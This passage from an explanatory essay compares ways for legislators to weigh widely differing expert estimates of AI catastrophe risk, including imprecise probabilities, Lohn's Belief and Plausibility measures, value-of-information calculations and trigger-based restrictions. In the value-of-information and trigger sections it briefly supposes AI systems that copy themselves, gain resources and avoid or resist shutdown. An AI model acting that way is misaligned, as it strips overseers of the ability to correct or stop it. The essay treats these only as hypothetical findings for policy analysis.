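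Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This test is strict enough to exclude the research programme in the example, which costs more than it saves if the risk is below 1 in 4,000. Better computer security might pass, because it also prevents ordinary crime. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways proposed that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Better computer security may meet that condition too, but still be far too little if the risk is 10%.

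### Sets of probabilities

A legislator who hears 0.1% from one expert and 10% from another could also keep both numbers and every number between them. Philosophers call such a set an imprecise probability. The usual rule is to prefer one plan to another only if the first does better under every probability in the set.

In the example, this rule favours the research programme over doing nothing. If the restriction is sure to work, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% prefers the programme and someone who puts it at 10% prefers the restriction, so a person who accepts the whole range can't use the rule to choose between them. They could add a second rule, such as choosing the plan with the best result under the most pessimistic probability, but then they would always act as if the risk were 10%, whatever the lower estimate was.

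In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a related method to policymakers. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 17%. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six, or 67%. Someone who has to give a single probability might say one in three, based on the sides they have seen.

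The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show. An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against. Another might have almost no evidence, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, and also say 25% because the ratio is the same. Lohn shows that the two groups in the 22-person study could have had equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. In that case, they would have disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know.

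Nobody asked the participants these questions, so this is only a possibility. Combining several experts' estimates is also awkward. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they have no view on how to assign the remaining probability, the combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign it all to there being no catastrophe, a standard rule gives 4%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He values the method mainly because it helps people explain what they mean.

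That is a good reason to use it in a hearing, but it is less useful for making a decision. If the evidence on AI is as thin as Lohn thinks, Belief will be close to zero and Plausibility close to 100%, and almost any policy could be right for some probability between them.

### Paying for information first

If a decision depends on an unknown quantity, learning more about it may be worthwhile. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of information in a question by how much its answer would be expected to change someone's estimate. For at least half the people in each group, the best question was 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

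But a changed estimate is useful to a decision-maker only if it can lead to a different choice. If the only options are again the research programme and a restriction that is sure to work, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% starts with the programme. Finding that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown would raise that estimate to 1%, and switching to the restriction would then save about $26 trillion. The skeptic gives this finding a 1% chance, so learning whether AI can do these things is worth up to $260 billion, far more than any evaluation costs.

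Someone who puts the risk at 10% would choose the restriction whatever the evaluators found, so the findings are worth nothing to that person. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, each year spent waiting for them without the restriction costs about $40 trillion. None of the events in the study would have lowered the worried group's median below 0.28%, the level at which the two plans are equally good. Even solving the problem of making AI safe would have left it at 2%.

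The worried person should care more than the skeptic about whether restrictions work. Suppose the restriction in the example is equally likely to halve the risk or to raise it by half. At a risk of 10%, the programme is then the better choice, and learning in advance whether the restriction would lower or raise the risk is worth about $175 trillion. To the skeptic at 0.1%, that knowledge is worth nothing, because the restriction costs too much even if it works. The two would therefore fund different research, and a government that takes both views seriously has reason to fund both kinds.

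These calculations depend on invented costs, and real research would never give such a clean answer. They also require a guess about how likely each answer is, which brings back the problem they were meant to avoid. And they don't help if the danger might arrive before the results.

A government can put the same idea into law by passing a restriction that takes effect only after a specified event. The skeptics accept that some findings should alarm them but expect never to see them, so they have little to lose by agreeing to make those findings the trigger. The worried group gets a restriction sooner than if it waited for the skeptics to change their minds, but perhaps still too late.

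A trigger would be hard to word. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people may imagine different things when asked, for example, whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture something harmless that meets the definition on a technicality. The skeptic would feel cheated if that set off a $10 trillion restriction.

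Sanders's 2026 proposal to ban superintelligence doesn't depend on a stated probability or a warning event. His argument that it is better to be "safe than sorry" avoids a choice between 0.1% and 10%, but it supports a ban only if the risk is above some level. With the costs in the example, and a ban that works as well as the restriction, that level is about 0.28%, which is higher than the median skeptic's estimate and far below the worried group's. To enforce the ban, officials would also need a test for superintelligence that works before anyone has built it.

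Lohn's proposal, from May 2026, is much more modest. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. Asking takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing at either level of risk. The proposal leaves the legislator to decide what to do with the answers.
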